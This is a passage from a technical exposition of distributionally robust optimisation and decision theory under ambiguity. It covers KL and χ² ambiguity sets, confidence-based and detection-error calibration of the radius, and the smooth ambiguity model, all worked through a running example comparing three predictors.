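In its closed form, a KL penalty ranks models by 𝔼<sub>P</sub>[e<sup>L/λ</sup>], just as expected utility with an exponential utility function does. One developer might use this objective because they distrust the training frequencies, while another might trust them completely and believe that a loss L causes harm e<sup>L/λ</sup>. At λ = 1 the expected harms are about 814 for predictor A, 51 for B and 148 for C, so both developers rank B first, C second and A third. They would also agree on the ranking of any other set of predictors, provided each has a definite loss in each condition.

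Strzalecki traces this observation back to work on control theory in the 1970s and concludes that choices among such acts cannot distinguish multiplier preferences from expected utility. These choices also cannot determine λ. A developer who minimises the expected value of a harm H that is always positive also minimises a KL-penalised worst case of the loss λ log H, for any positive λ. Penalties based on other divergences still give probabilistically sophisticated preferences, but not expected utility.

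Strzalecki separates the two developers by adding lotteries with known odds. Suppose a new predictor tosses a fair coin for each case and has a loss of 0 or 10 depending on the toss, whatever the weather. The developer who distrusts the weather frequencies still trusts the coin, so this developer averages over the toss first and considers the predictor as bad as C, which has a constant loss of 5. The developer with exponential harm applies the exponential to each realised loss and considers the predictor as bad as a constant loss of 9.3. Someone with multiplier preferences follows expected utility both among lotteries and among bets on the states, but is more averse to uncertainty about the states than to lotteries.

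The trusted odds don't have to be objective. In a second version of the theory, the state has two parts, a and b, and the person has a subjective distribution over each. In terms of losses the criterion is

$$\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{P_b}\Big[\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{P_a}[L]/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

A car developer might let a be sensor noise, measured in a laboratory, and b be the weather. The developer then averages over a and takes a penalised worst case over b only. The corresponding axiom says that if the developer considers two acts that depend only on b equally good, then letting an event that depends only on a decide between them must be at least as good as either one. The developer has to specify which variable to average over and which to give the worst case, because the loss function and the joint reference distribution do not determine this.

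### Classification with zero-one loss

The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Hu, Niu and colleagues showed in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016, published at a conference in 2018) that divergence-based robustness has almost no effect on the ranking of classifiers under this loss. Because the loss takes only two values, the error rate determines its whole distribution, so a law-invariant objective can depend only on the error rate. Over a KL ball of radius 0.5, a classifier with a 5% error rate has a worst-case error rate of about 38%, and one with a 10% error rate has just under 50%. The classifier that is better on the training distribution is therefore still better in the worst case.

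The result requires a worst-case error rate below 100%. At radius 3 both classifiers reach 100% and the objective cannot rank them.

The zero-one loss is hard to train on, so developers use a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues have two results for this case. The first assumes a differentiable f, access to the true distribution and a model class containing every measurable function. For a broad class of standard losses, some robust solution then makes the same predictions as the classifier with the lowest error rate on the training distribution. The second covers finite data and restricted models with a single real-valued output. Any stationary point of the robust objective is then also a stationary point of ERM with a *steeper* loss, meaning one that reacts more strongly to badly misclassified examples. The exponential loss, for example, is steeper than the logistic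 loss.

Robust training may still change the predictions of a restricted model, because two losses that lead to the same classifier in an unlimited model class can lead to different ones in a restricted class. Hu and colleagues argue that nothing steers this change toward lower error under shifted distributions, and that a steeper loss makes training sensitive to outliers. They don't extend the criticism to regression. A regressor trained and tested with the same loss can be robust in terms of that loss, though outliers are still a danger.

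Their remedy is to let the frequencies of groups change but hold the distribution within each group fixed. With a χ² ball of small radius δ on the group frequencies, the worst-case error rate is the ordinary error rate plus √δ times the standard deviation of the error rate across groups. Suppose one classifier is wrong 10% of the time in every condition, and another is always wrong in condition 3 and never wrong elsewhere. If both have an ordinary error rate of 10%, their worst-case error rates at δ = 0.25 are 10% and 25%.

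Hu and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with linear models, a KL ball of radius 0.5 and classes as the groups. Group-based training had a lower worst-case error rate than ERM on seven of the eight and about the same on the other. On a small blood-donation dataset, the worst-case rate fell from 62.3% to 36.7%, while the ordinary error rate rose from 22.4% to 33.4%. With finer subcategories as the groups, an unstructured divergence ball did worse than ERM on all four datasets, even by the worst-case measure. The group-based method's advantage is unsurprising because it was trained against nearly the same quantity that the test measured, so the failure of the unstructured ball is better evidence for the theory.

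### Sets that distinguish known from unknown frequencies

A set built from several reference distributions can express ambiguity directly, as the maxmin set for Ellsberg's urns did by varying only the odds for the unknown urn.

With group mixtures, a developer can distrust the group frequencies while trusting the distribution within each group, much like in Strzalecki's two-part state. But a divergence ball over the group frequencies treats two equally common groups alike, even if the developer measured one frequency and guessed the other. To distinguish them, the developer has to set separate limits for each group.

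A Wasserstein ball breaks law invariance because it uses distances between data points. If two classifiers have the same error rate, the one whose correct answers change after slight alterations to the images has the higher worst-case error rate. This difference depends on how close the data points are to one another, which may have nothing to do with how well the developer knows their frequencies. The developer can, however, choose a distance that represents that knowledge. In the urn example, one could set the distance between colours to 1 for the unknown urn and to infinity for the known urn. A radius of 0.2 then gives $30 for the unknown urn and $50 for the known urn, as before.

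### Separating the two attitudes

Fadina, Liu and Wang (2021), in *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty*, treat the loss and the set of plausible distributions as two separate inputs. A regulator may require every bank to use the same risk measure, and two banks with identical portfolios can still report different numbers because their models differ. Fadina and colleagues characterise criteria of the form

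$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal{Q}}\psi(\text{distribution of }L\text{ under }P)$$

Here ψ is a law-invariant measure such as CVaR, which expresses the attitude to risk, and 𝒬 contains the plausible distributions. This form follows if adding a distribution to 𝒬 never lowers the result, the result never exceeds the worst value under any single distribution, and equal loss distributions always receive equal values. Fadina and colleagues themselves raise an objection to the first condition, that a new scenario in which the loss looks safe might reasonably reassure a risk manager.

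The last condition has two parts. Under any one scenario, two losses with the same distribution must receive the same value. A loss must also receive the same value under any two scenarios that give it the same distribution. A variational penalty can violate the second part. For example, a manager may accept a risk in a good economy but not in a recession, even if the loss has the same distribution in both.

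In the weather example, the developer can use either the average loss or the CVaR at α = 0.2, and can compute it with either the training frequencies or the worst-case frequency of condition 3 between 0.05 and 0.3.

| Attitude to risk | Training frequencies only | Worst frequency from 0.05 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | A 2.10, B 2.70, C 5.00: choose A | A 3.63, B 3.43, C 5.00: choose B |
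| CVaR at α = 0.2 | A 5.5, B 4.5, C 5.0: choose B | A 9.0, B 6.0, C 5.0: choose C |

A choice of B is compatible with risk aversion alone and with ambiguity aversion alone.

Van Oosten and Wang call Fadina and colleagues' order of calculation *evaluate-then-aggregate*, because the person evaluates the act under each distribution before combining the results. They propose the reverse, *aggregate-then-evaluate*, in which the person first forms a single distribution for each act, with ambiguity already taken into account, and then applies an attitude to risk. In their example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. One bet pays $4 for red, another $6 for blue and a third $5 for yellow, while a fourth option pays $1 for certain. The person treats blue as having probability 0.25 and yellow 0.28, which sum to less than their known combined probability of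 two-thirds. If the person is risk-neutral, blue ranks first, then yellow, red and the sure dollar. With a square-root utility function the order reverses completely, although the attitude to ambiguity is the same.

Those numbers are *matching probabilities*. A person's matching probability for an event is the known chance of winning that makes a bet as good to them as a bet on the event with the same prize. In Van Oosten and Wang's main model, one person is more ambiguity-averse than another if and only if the first person's matching probability is no higher than the second's for every event, even if the two have different attitudes to risk. A person is ambiguity-neutral if their matching probabilities form a probability distribution.

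By this test, a learner with a single divergence ball is ambiguity-neutral if the ball lets the known odds vary along with everything else. The learner then matches each event to a known event of the same reference probability, whatever the radius. If the ball instead fixes the known urn at even odds, the matching probabilities of red and black from the unknown urn are both 0.3.

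## Should data or attitude set the size of the ambiguity set?

After choosing which frequencies to distrust, a developer still has to decide how much to distrust them. On a statistical reading, the ambiguity set is a confidence region that contains the true distribution with a chosen probability and shrinks as data accumulate. On a preference reading, the set also depends on the person, so a cautious developer has a larger set than a relaxed one who has seen the same data. Bariletto and colleagues, citing a 2004 paper by Ghirardato and co-authors, note that the size of a maxmin set reflects both the ambiguity a person faces and their aversion to it.

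### Twenty cases or a hundred

In the weather example, the choice under a worst case moves from A to B once the frequency t of condition 3 can exceed 0.25. Suppose the developer estimates t from a sample and takes the worst case over a Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. If the sample has n cases and the observed frequency is t̂, the interval contains every t with

$$\frac{(\hat t-t)^2}{t(1-t)}\le\frac{z^2}{n}$$

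where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 1.28 for 80%. Conditions 1 and 2 share the remainder in the ratio 2 to 1, as before.

| Cases of condition 3 | Confidence | Range of t | Worst case for A | Worst case for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 20 | 95% | 0.03 to 0.30 | 3.6 | 3.4 | B |
| 10 in 100 | 95% | 0.06 to 0.17 | 2.7 | 3.0 | A |
| 2 in 20 | 80% | 0.04 to 0.22 | 3.0 | 3.1 | A |

Either more data or less caution moves the choice from B back to A. With 20 cases, the developer chooses B at any confidence level above about 88%. With 100 cases, the developer chooses B only at levels above 99.9%.

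The sample size and the confidence level enter the formula only through z²/n, so a developer with 20 cases who wants 80% confidence has the same interval as one with 100 cases who wants 99.6%. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem would recover that interval from a full record of either developer's preferences, but not z and n separately.

### A radius that shrinks as 1/n

The same ratio appears in general learning problems. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, take the worst case over a divergence ball around the empirical distribution with radius ρ/n. They scale the divergence so that f″(1) = 2, which the χ² divergence already satisfies. With the usual KL divergence, the radius is ρ/(2n). For large n, the worst case over the ball is

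$$\sup_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[L]\approx\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[L]+\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P_n}(L)}$$

By the central limit theorem, the probability that the sample average is within the square-root term of the true expected loss approaches P(|Z| ≤ √ρ), where Z is a standard normal variable. This limit is 95% when ρ = 3.84, the 95th percentile of the χ² distribution with one degree of freedom. The unknown variance needs no separate estimate because the ball adjusts automatically to the spread of the losses.

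Duchi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the lowest expected loss that any model in the class can achieve. They compute this optimal loss for each distribution in the ball, and the range of these values contains the true optimal loss with a probability that tends to 95% as the sample grows. A developer who needs only an upper bound can use ρ = 2.71.

Exact coverage requires that a single model be best under the true distribution. If the true t were 0.25, A and B would tie, and the upper bound would fall below the optimal loss more often than the confidence level allows, because either model's bound could be too low.

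### Why covering the whole distribution needs a larger set

An older, simpler argument for DRO is that if the ball contains the true distribution with probability 95%, then with at least that probability every model's worst-case loss is at or above its true expected loss. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) shows that with k possible states, this argument requires the χ² distribution that sets the radius to have k − 1 degrees of freedom instead of one. At 95% confidence, ρ rises from 3.84 to 5.99 for three states and to 31.4 for 21 states.

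The χ² divergence explains the difference. If P₀ is the true distribution, then

$$\sum_z\frac{\big(P_0(z)-\hat P_n(z)\big)^2}{\hat P_n(z)}=\max_L\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[L]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[L]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P_n}(L)}$$

The maximum is over every possible loss profile, so a ball large enough to contain the true distribution protects a developer against errors in the expected loss of all possible models at once, including models nobody could train.

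In the weather example with 20 cases, a χ² ball of radius 3.84/20 gives worst-case losses of 3.13 for A and 3.22 for B, so the developer chooses A. A ball of radius 5.99/20 gives 3.38 and 3.35, so the developer chooses B. Only the quantity to cover has changed, not the data or the confidence level. The smaller ball also disagrees with the 95% Wilson interval, which led to B, because the ball uses the variance at the observed frequency of 0.1, while the Wilson interval uses the larger variance at each candidate frequency. The two methods agree in large samples, but 20 cases are too few.

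Lam simulated a newsvendor who orders 30 units and faces random demand with a mean of about 20. In each of 1,000 repetitions, Lam drew 30 observations of demand and computed the lowest and highest expected loss over a ball of distributions. With k − 1 degrees of freedom, the nominal 95% interval between these two values contained the true expected loss in 99.6% of repetitions when demand had five possible values and in all of them when it had ten or more. With one degree of freedom, coverage was between 94% and 96%.

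The smaller ball covers one expected loss well even though it often does not contain the true distribution. If demand is continuous, the ball contains only reweightings of the observed demands, so it cannot contain the true distribution. Its interval still covered the true expected loss in 91.9% of repetitions with 20 observations and 94.5% with 50. It is hard to interpret this ball as a set of priors, because a person would have to regard its distributions as the plausible ones while knowing that none of them can be right. The ball is better understood here as a device for computing a bound.

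A developer who compares many models needs a bound that holds for all of them at once. Lam derives the radius for this case from the correlations among the models' losses. This radius is larger than the radius for one model, but only slightly larger for A and B, because their losses have a correlation of 0.98.

Wasserstein balls are harder to calibrate in this way. Duchi and colleagues contrast their error, which shrinks as n<sup>−1/2</sup>, with the error in an earlier Wasserstein guarantee, which shrinks as n<sup>−1/d</sup> for d-dimensional data. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes four times as much data at the first rate and about a thousand times as much at the second.

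### What the sample size leaves out

The 1/n rule assumes independent cases. If the 20 camera images came from two or three days of driving, they would contain much less information than 20 separate days. For data from a suitable Markov chain, Duchi and colleagues show that coverage tends to

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\chi^2_1\le\rho\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(L)}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where σ² is the variance of the loss plus twice its covariances with all later losses. If σ² is four times the ordinary variance, a nominal 95% interval covers the truth only 67% of the time.

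A more serious problem is that a confidence region describes only the distribution that produced the sample. With a million training images, the interval for t would shrink almost to a point, and a developer who used it would choose A. But the car might later operate somewhere with far more fog. A set that allows for such a change should not shrink as 1/n, and the training sample alone cannot determine how large it should be.

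### Calibration by detection errors

Macroeconomists decide how much misspecification to fear differently. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, by Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), a person has multiplier preferences, so each penalty weight λ implies a worst-case model. The economist then asks how often a statistical test between this model and the reference model would pick the wrong one, given the data the person has.

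Let P be the reference model, Q the worst-case model and Λ the likelihood of the whole data record under Q divided by its likelihood under P. A likelihood ratio test picks whichever model makes the record more likely. If each model is equally likely to be the true one, the average probability of error is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\min(\Lambda,1)\big]\ \le\ \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\sqrt{\Lambda}\big]=\tfrac12\Big(\sum_z\sqrt{P(z)\,Q(z)}\Big)^{N}$$

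The last step applies to N independent cases. An error probability near one half means the data cannot distinguish the models. A probability near zero means the data would almost certainly have revealed the worst-case model already if it were true, so there is little reason to guard against it. The economist lowers λ until the error probability reaches a chosen threshold.

In the weather example, the developer abandons A when λ falls below about 5.2. At that point, A's worst-case distribution gives condition 3 a frequency of 0.33. The bound on the error probability is 21% with 20 cases and 0.7% with 100. Abandoning A is therefore reasonable with 20 cases but looks excessive with 100, which is much the same conclusion as with the Wilson intervals.

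QuantEcon's online lecture *Doubts or Variability?* describes the main use of this method. Shares have earned much more than safe bonds. If consumption follows a random walk, Thomas Tallarini's model fits the gap only when investors have a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 50, which Robert Lucas considered implausible. In 2009 Barillas and co-authors reinterpreted the same preferences as modest doubts about the model. With the lecture's parameters, the investor fears that consumption will grow by about 0.37% per period instead of 0.50%. A test on the 235 periods of data would confuse the two growth rates about 3% of the time. If the threshold for this error rate were 10%, doubts could account for a coefficient of only about 34. The amount of risk aversion that doubts can replace therefore depends on a threshold set by convention, like a confidence level.

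The method also makes λ reflect information as well as attitude. Hansen, Sargent and Wang's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering* uses detection errors to constrain a parameter that governs the "taste for robustness", and Hansen and Sargent's *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (2010) uses them to find "empirically plausible amounts of robustness". A taste should stay the same when the data record gets longer, but λ has to rise to keep meeting a fixed detection threshold.

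Anderson and colleagues recommend detection errors as a practical way to specify the priors in Gilboa and Schmeidler's model. The person in their own model discounts the future, and the data needed to rule out the worrying alternatives would take so long to arrive that the person treats misspecification as permanent rather than as something to resolve by learning.

### Cross-validation and the mean–variance trade-off

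Machine-learning developers usually tune a parameter by its performance on data held out from training. Tuning the radius this way often removes the robustness, because held-out cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. In the weather example, A therefore does better on them, apart from sampling error.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, found a similar problem in a portfolio of ten assets with 50 months of data. They used the bootstrap, which draws artificial samples from the data with replacement, to estimate how solutions would perform on new data. The non-robust portfolio had the highest average utility, so choosing by average utility alone would mean using no robustness. But the usual confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99% gave very conservative portfolios. Gotoh and colleagues object that these levels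 take no account of the data or the objective and have no connection to good performance on new data.

Their alternative is to look at the variance of the outcome as well as its average. They write the penalty as the divergence divided by δ, so a higher δ means more robustness. In the portfolio problem, δ = 3 reduced the variance by 42% and expected utility by only 0.07%. In a logistic regression fitted to 569 breast cancer cases, δ = 0.2 gave the best average log-likelihood, 1.1% better than ordinary maximum likelihood, with 33% less variance. At δ = 0.4, the average was about the same as for maximum likelihood and the variance was almost 40% lower.

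Gotoh and colleagues prove that small amounts of robustness generally have this effect when the reward is concave. The non-robust solution already maximises the average reward on the training data, so the average is nearly flat around it. A small move therefore reduces the average by order δ² but the variance by order δ. Their results do not cover large δ and apply only to models that can change gradually. With only three predictors, moving from A to B reduces the variance of the loss by 74%, from 5.49 to 1.41, but raises the average loss by 29%.

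*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) extends the trade-off to other ambiguity sets. Sensitivity here is how quickly the worst-case loss rises as the set starts to grow. For smooth divergences it is the standard deviation of the loss, and for total variation distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, it is the gap between the highest and lowest loss. The data determine the curve of average loss against sensitivity, and the developer chooses a point on it according to their attitude. But the curve still describes variation under the reference distribution, so for a divergence ball that choice expresses an attitude to risk.

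Another method, which Gotoh and colleagues call *satisficing*, starts from a loss the developer can tolerate and finds the model that stays within it over the largest set. If the tolerable loss is 3.5, A stays within it until t reaches 0.28 and B until 0.32, so B is better. If it is 3, the limits are 0.22 for A and 0.18 for B, so A is better. The developer has to know what loss is acceptable but doesn't have to choose a radius.

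### Separating information from attitude

A developer can state information and attitude as two separate inputs. The data determine a set 𝒬 at a conventional confidence level, and a number ε from 0 to 1 expresses how far the developer moves from the observed frequencies toward the worst case:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[L]+\varepsilon\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]$$

With two cases in 20 and the 95% interval, the developer chooses B if ε is above about 0.75, but with ten cases in 100 the developer chooses A whatever ε is.

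Expected loss is linear in the distribution, so this criterion is the same as taking the worst case over the smaller set of mixtures (1 − ε)P̂<sub>n</sub> + εQ, with Q in 𝒬. The criterion satisfies all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, and under their theorem the developer's preferences determine only this smaller set. Someone who observes those preferences therefore cannot tell a moderate attitude applied to a large set from an extreme attitude applied to a small one.

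An experimenter can separate attitude from data by controlling the information subjects receive. Suppose they learn that Ellsberg's unknown urn holds between 30 and 70 red balls. If a person with utility linear in money values a $100 bet on either colour at $38, that person acts as though the chance of winning could be as low as 0.38. This is 60% of the way from even odds to the announced limit of 0.3, so ε is 0.6.

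Training data come without announced limits. A developer with ε = 0.6 and the 95% interval behaves almost exactly like one with ε = 1 and the 80% interval, at both 20 and 100 cases, so even choices made at several sample sizes would hardly distinguish them. The division between information and attitude depends on which confidence level is taken to represent the information, and the data do not determine that level.

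### Adapting to an unknown degree of aversion

Andrews and colleagues accept that a researcher must supply one number for the degree of misspecification aversion, since without such aversion the usual optimality results apply. Because a researcher may not know this number, they also look for adaptive estimators, which perform well across many degrees of aversion instead of being optimal for one.

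The three predictors give a simple version, which compares each predictor's penalised worst-case loss at each λ with the lowest available at that λ. A's loss is up to 80% higher than the lowest, when λ is close to zero. C's is 138% higher when λ is infinite. B's is never more than 29% higher, so a developer with no idea of the right λ could reasonably choose B. This rule assumes that every λ is equally relevant and that shortfalls should be measured as ratios.

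Andrews and colleagues study problems with one unknown parameter, one moment condition (an average that the model predicts) and squared error. They find that two simple classes of estimators adapt nearly as well as much more flexible ones. This agrees with a 2025 finding by Armstrong and co-authors. The result gives economists a usable default for such problems, but a neural network has millions of parameters and its developer rarely has a moment condition.

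## What if the learner has beliefs over the distributions in the set?

A plain ambiguity set treats all its distributions alike, even if the developer thinks some are much more likely than others. The smooth ambiguity model adds a belief over the distributions and a separate function for the developer's attitude to not knowing which one is correct.

### The smooth ambiguity model

In the model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, a person computes an act's expected utility under each candidate distribution, applies a function φ to each result, and averages according to a belief μ over the distributions. In terms of losses, with R<sub>p</sub>(θ) for the expected loss under p, the developer solves

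$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mu}\big[\varphi(R_p(\theta))\big]$$

For an ambiguity-averse developer φ is increasing and convex, so a high expected loss under one distribution hurts more than an equally low one under another helps. (With utilities, φ is concave.)

Suppose the developer thinks that the frequency t of condition 3 is either 0.05 or 0.35, with equal probability, and that conditions 1 and 2 share the remainder in the ratio 2 to 1.

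| Predictor | Expected loss at t = 0.05 | Expected loss at t = 0.35 | Plain average | Equivalent under φ(x) = e<sup>x</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.72 | 4.02 | 2.87 | 3.42 |
| B | 2.52 | 3.62 | 3.07 | 3.21 |
| C | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The last column gives the constant loss that the developer considers as bad as the predictor, here the logarithm of the average of e<sup>x</sup>. The developer would choose A by plain averaging but B with the exponential, because A's two expected losses are 2.3 apart and B's are only 1.1 apart.

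If φ is linear, the developer is ambiguity-neutral and cares only about the averaged distribution, which has t = 0.2. If instead φ(x) = e<sup>x/β</sup>, then as β falls toward zero, the equivalent approaches the highest expected loss under any distribution that μ gives positive probability. That loss is 4.02 for A and 3.62 for B. Klibanoff and colleagues therefore describe maxmin expected utility as a limiting case with infinite ambiguity aversion. The developer switches from A to B when β falls below about 2.4.

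### Separating belief from attitude

Klibanoff and colleagues present their model as a way to keep what a person knows apart from how cautious the person is, which a maxmin set does not do. They derive it from three assumptions:

1. Among lotteries with known odds, the person maximises expected utility with a utility function u.
2. Among bets on which distribution is correct, the person also maximises expected utility, with a belief μ and a possibly different utility function v.
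3. The person values an ordinary act like a bet on the correct distribution that pays, under each p, the sure amount the act would be worth if p were known.

The function φ converts u into v. An ambiguity-averse person dislikes risk about which distribution is correct more than risk in a lottery. Another axiom requires u and v to stay the same when the set of distributions the person considers possible changes, so new information changes μ but not φ.

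The developer's equivalents show the two influences. The narrow belief puts equal probability on 0.15 and 0.25, so it has the same average as the wide one.

| Belief about t | More averse (β = 1) | Less averse (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or 0.35 | A 3.42, B 3.21: choose B | A 3.00, B 3.10: choose A |
| 0.15 or 0.25 | A 2.94, B 3.08: choose A | A 2.88, B 3.07: choose A |

As with confidence intervals, either better information or less aversion to ambiguity moves the developer's choice back to A. An observer could tell which of the two caused the change only by seeing the developer bet on t itself.

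### A penalty on beliefs

With the exponential φ, the smooth model is a KL-penalised worst case in which the uncertain state is the distribution p instead of a data point. Substituting μ for the reference distribution and R<sub>p</sub>(θ) for the loss in the log-exponential formula gives

$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mu}\big[e^{R_p(\theta)/\beta}\big]=\sup_{M}\big\{\mathbb{E}_{p\sim M}[R_p(\theta)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(M\|\mu)\big\}$$

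The supremum is over alternative beliefs M. At β = 1, the worst belief for A puts 91% on t = 0.35. A's expected loss under that belief is 3.81 and the penalty is 0.39, so the penalized loss is 3.42. The worst belief for B puts 75% on t = 0.35.

Each belief M also implies one averaged distribution over data points. The criterion is therefore a variational preference over ordinary loss profiles, and the penalty for a data distribution is the smallest penalty for changing the belief to one that implies it. In the example, the penalty is zero at t = 0.2, rises to β log 2 at 0.05 and 0.35, and is infinite outside that range. The developer therefore never prepares for t = 0.5, however small β is.

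Other convex functions need not give variational preferences. Under a variational preference, the ranking never changes when all losses fall by the same amount. With φ(x) = x², A scores 9.54 and B scores 9.71, so A is better. But if every loss in the table were lower by 1, the scores would be 4.81 and 4.57, and B would be better.

### Beliefs from a Dirichlet process

To use the model for learning, a developer needs a belief over data distributions that responds to data. Bariletto and Ho (2024), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use a Dirichlet process, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. It has a centre p₀, the developer's prior guess, and a concentration α, which acts like a number of imaginary observations. With only three conditions it reduces to a Dirichlet distribution over their frequencies. After n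 observations, the updated belief is another Dirichlet process with concentration α + n and centre

$$\bar p=\frac{n}{\alpha+n}\hat P_n+\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+n}p_0$$

Their objective is the smooth criterion with this posterior as μ, so it is a true instance of the smooth ambiguity model. To compute it, they draw distributions from the posterior, find the learner's expected loss under each, apply φ and average. During training, drawn distributions with higher expected loss get more weight in the gradient.

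The belief already affects training when φ is linear. The developer then minimises the expected loss under p̄, a weighted average of the training loss and the loss under the prior guess. Suppose that the task is linear regression with squared error and that under p₀ the response and all the inputs are independent standard normal variables. The expected loss under p₀ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[(y-\theta^{\top}x)^2\big]=1+\|\theta\|^2$$

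The objective is therefore that of ridge regression, which adds the squared size of the coefficients, multiplied here by α/n, to the training loss. On this reading, ridge regression is what an ambiguity-neutral person would do if they started from the guess that the inputs are uninformative about the response. Bariletto and Ho also recover the lasso, which penalises the coefficients' absolute values, but this requires p₀ to depend on the coefficients under consideration, which makes it hard to call p₀ a belief.

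The curvature of φ adds a second effect. Under the posterior, the variance of a model's expected loss is the variance of its loss under p̄ divided by α + n + 1. With the exponential φ and weak ambiguity aversion, the equivalent loss is therefore approximately

$$R_{\bar p}(\theta)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\bar p}(L)}{2\beta(\alpha+n+1)}$$

With 20 weather cases at the training frequencies, a negligible α and β = 1, the second term is 0.13 for A and 0.03 for B, which is too small to close the gap of 0.6 between their average losses. At a fixed β, the second term shrinks as 1/n, faster than the 1/√n term of a divergence ball whose radius falls as 1/n.

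The formula also suggests a limitation, which holds exactly. Replacing each data point with the model's loss at that point gives another Dirichlet process, centred on the distribution of the loss under p̄. The criterion is therefore law-invariant with p̄ as the reference. A learner whose belief is centred on a distribution that gives Ellsberg's two urns the same odds is indifferent between them, as is a learner with a single divergence ball. The smooth model can produce Ellsberg's pattern, but only with a belief in which every distribution gives the known urn even odds.

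### What the experiments found

Bariletto and Ho tested the method on three real datasets. They trained on many small batches of 20 or 30 cases and measured the loss on held-out cases. The table shows the average loss, with the standard deviation across batches in brackets, both in thousandths.

| Dataset | No regularisation | Absolute-value penalty | Dirichlet process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 14.2 (12.7) | 0.7 (0.06) | 0.6 (0.04) |
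| Wine quality | 1.4 (0.4) | 0.9 (0.08) | 0.9 (0.06) |
| Liver disorders | 1.2 (0.5) | 0.9 (0.1) | 0.7 (0.07) |

The new method's average loss is equal to or slightly lower than with the absolute-value penalty, and its standard deviation is lower by a quarter to just over a third. The held-out cases came from the same datasets, so the experiments test stability with little data, not performance under a changed distribution. They also do not include the same method with a linear φ, which would show whether the prior guess or the ambiguity aversion produced the gain.

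Bariletto and Ho made that comparison in their simulations. In one simulation, they drew 200 samples of 100 cases with 90 inputs, only five of which mattered, and reported that the ambiguity-averse version had better and less variable results than the neutral one. But they multiplied the squared error by 0.001 for numerical stability and set β = 1. The responses have a variance of about 11, so a model that always predicts zero has a scaled loss of about 0.011, and the slope of φ there is only 1% steeper than at zero loss. Because φ is almost a straight line over that range, its curvature can hardly account for much of the gain. The simulation of distributions or the optimiser may account for more.

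Bariletto and colleagues later extended the method to several groups, using a belief under which the groups' distributions are related. With linear φ, the criterion for a group with 10 cases and a concentration of 10 puts half the weight on the group's own average loss and the rest on a mixture of the pooled average and the prior guess. The criterion for a small group therefore uses information from large groups, which the worst-group objective does not provide for.

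### Bayesian methods that only resemble the smooth model

Several other robust methods also start from a posterior. Bariletto and Ho contrast their criterion with work by Shapiro and co-authors (2023), among others, which uses beliefs over the parameters of a statistical model and obtains robustness from ambiguity sets or risk measures. One such design, *Bayesian DRO*, puts a divergence ball around each parametric model, takes the worst case inside each ball, and averages the results over the posterior:

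$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mu}\Big[\sup_{Q:\,D(Q\|P_t)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\Big]$$

In the example, with equal belief in t = 0.05 and 0.35 and a χ² ball of radius 0.04, this gives 3.41 for A and 3.34 for B. The developer chooses B, as with the exponential φ, but here the average over t is linear, so the developer is neutral about which model is correct and cautious about errors in each model. The average of the worst-case losses equals the worst-case expected loss over all mixtures that take one distribution from each ball and weight them by the beliefs. Bayesian DRO is therefore an instance of maxmin expected utility, whereas the smooth model with a strictly convex φ generally is not.

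A posterior can also determine the size of a single ambiguity set. Ma, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities*, assume that the data come from a mixture of known distributions with unknown weights, like the three weather conditions. They define a target set around the true weights, whose radius expresses the decision-maker's tolerance for error, and choose the smallest ball around the estimated weights that contains the target set with a given posterior probability. More data shrink the ball toward the tolerance radius but not to a point, so decisions can remain cautious even with a large sample. The method then takes an ordinary worst case over the ball, regardless of how probable the posterior makes each distribution inside it. For comparison, two cases of condition 3 in 20 and a uniform prior give a central 95% posterior interval for t from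 0.03 to 0.30, which matches the Wilson interval and again leads to B.

In reinforcement learning, which trains a policy through rewards, a *soft-robust* objective averages a policy's return over a distribution of possible environments instead of taking the worst return. This is the smooth model with a linear φ, so it is ambiguity-neutral despite its name. It still differs from training in one simulator with averaged transition probabilities. Suppose a robot survives each step with probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.5 in another, and the two are equally likely. Its average chance of surviving two steps is (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53, but in a simulator with the averaged probability of 0.7 it would be 0.49. Averaging preserves the objective only when it is applied to distributions over whole histories, rather than to each step's probabilities.

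Some soft-robust objectives combine the average return with the average over the worst environments, which does express ambiguity aversion. Half the plain average plus half the worst expected loss gives 3.44 for A and 3.34 for B. But this objective is a worst case over beliefs and does not use a curve φ.

### Epstein's objection and the reply

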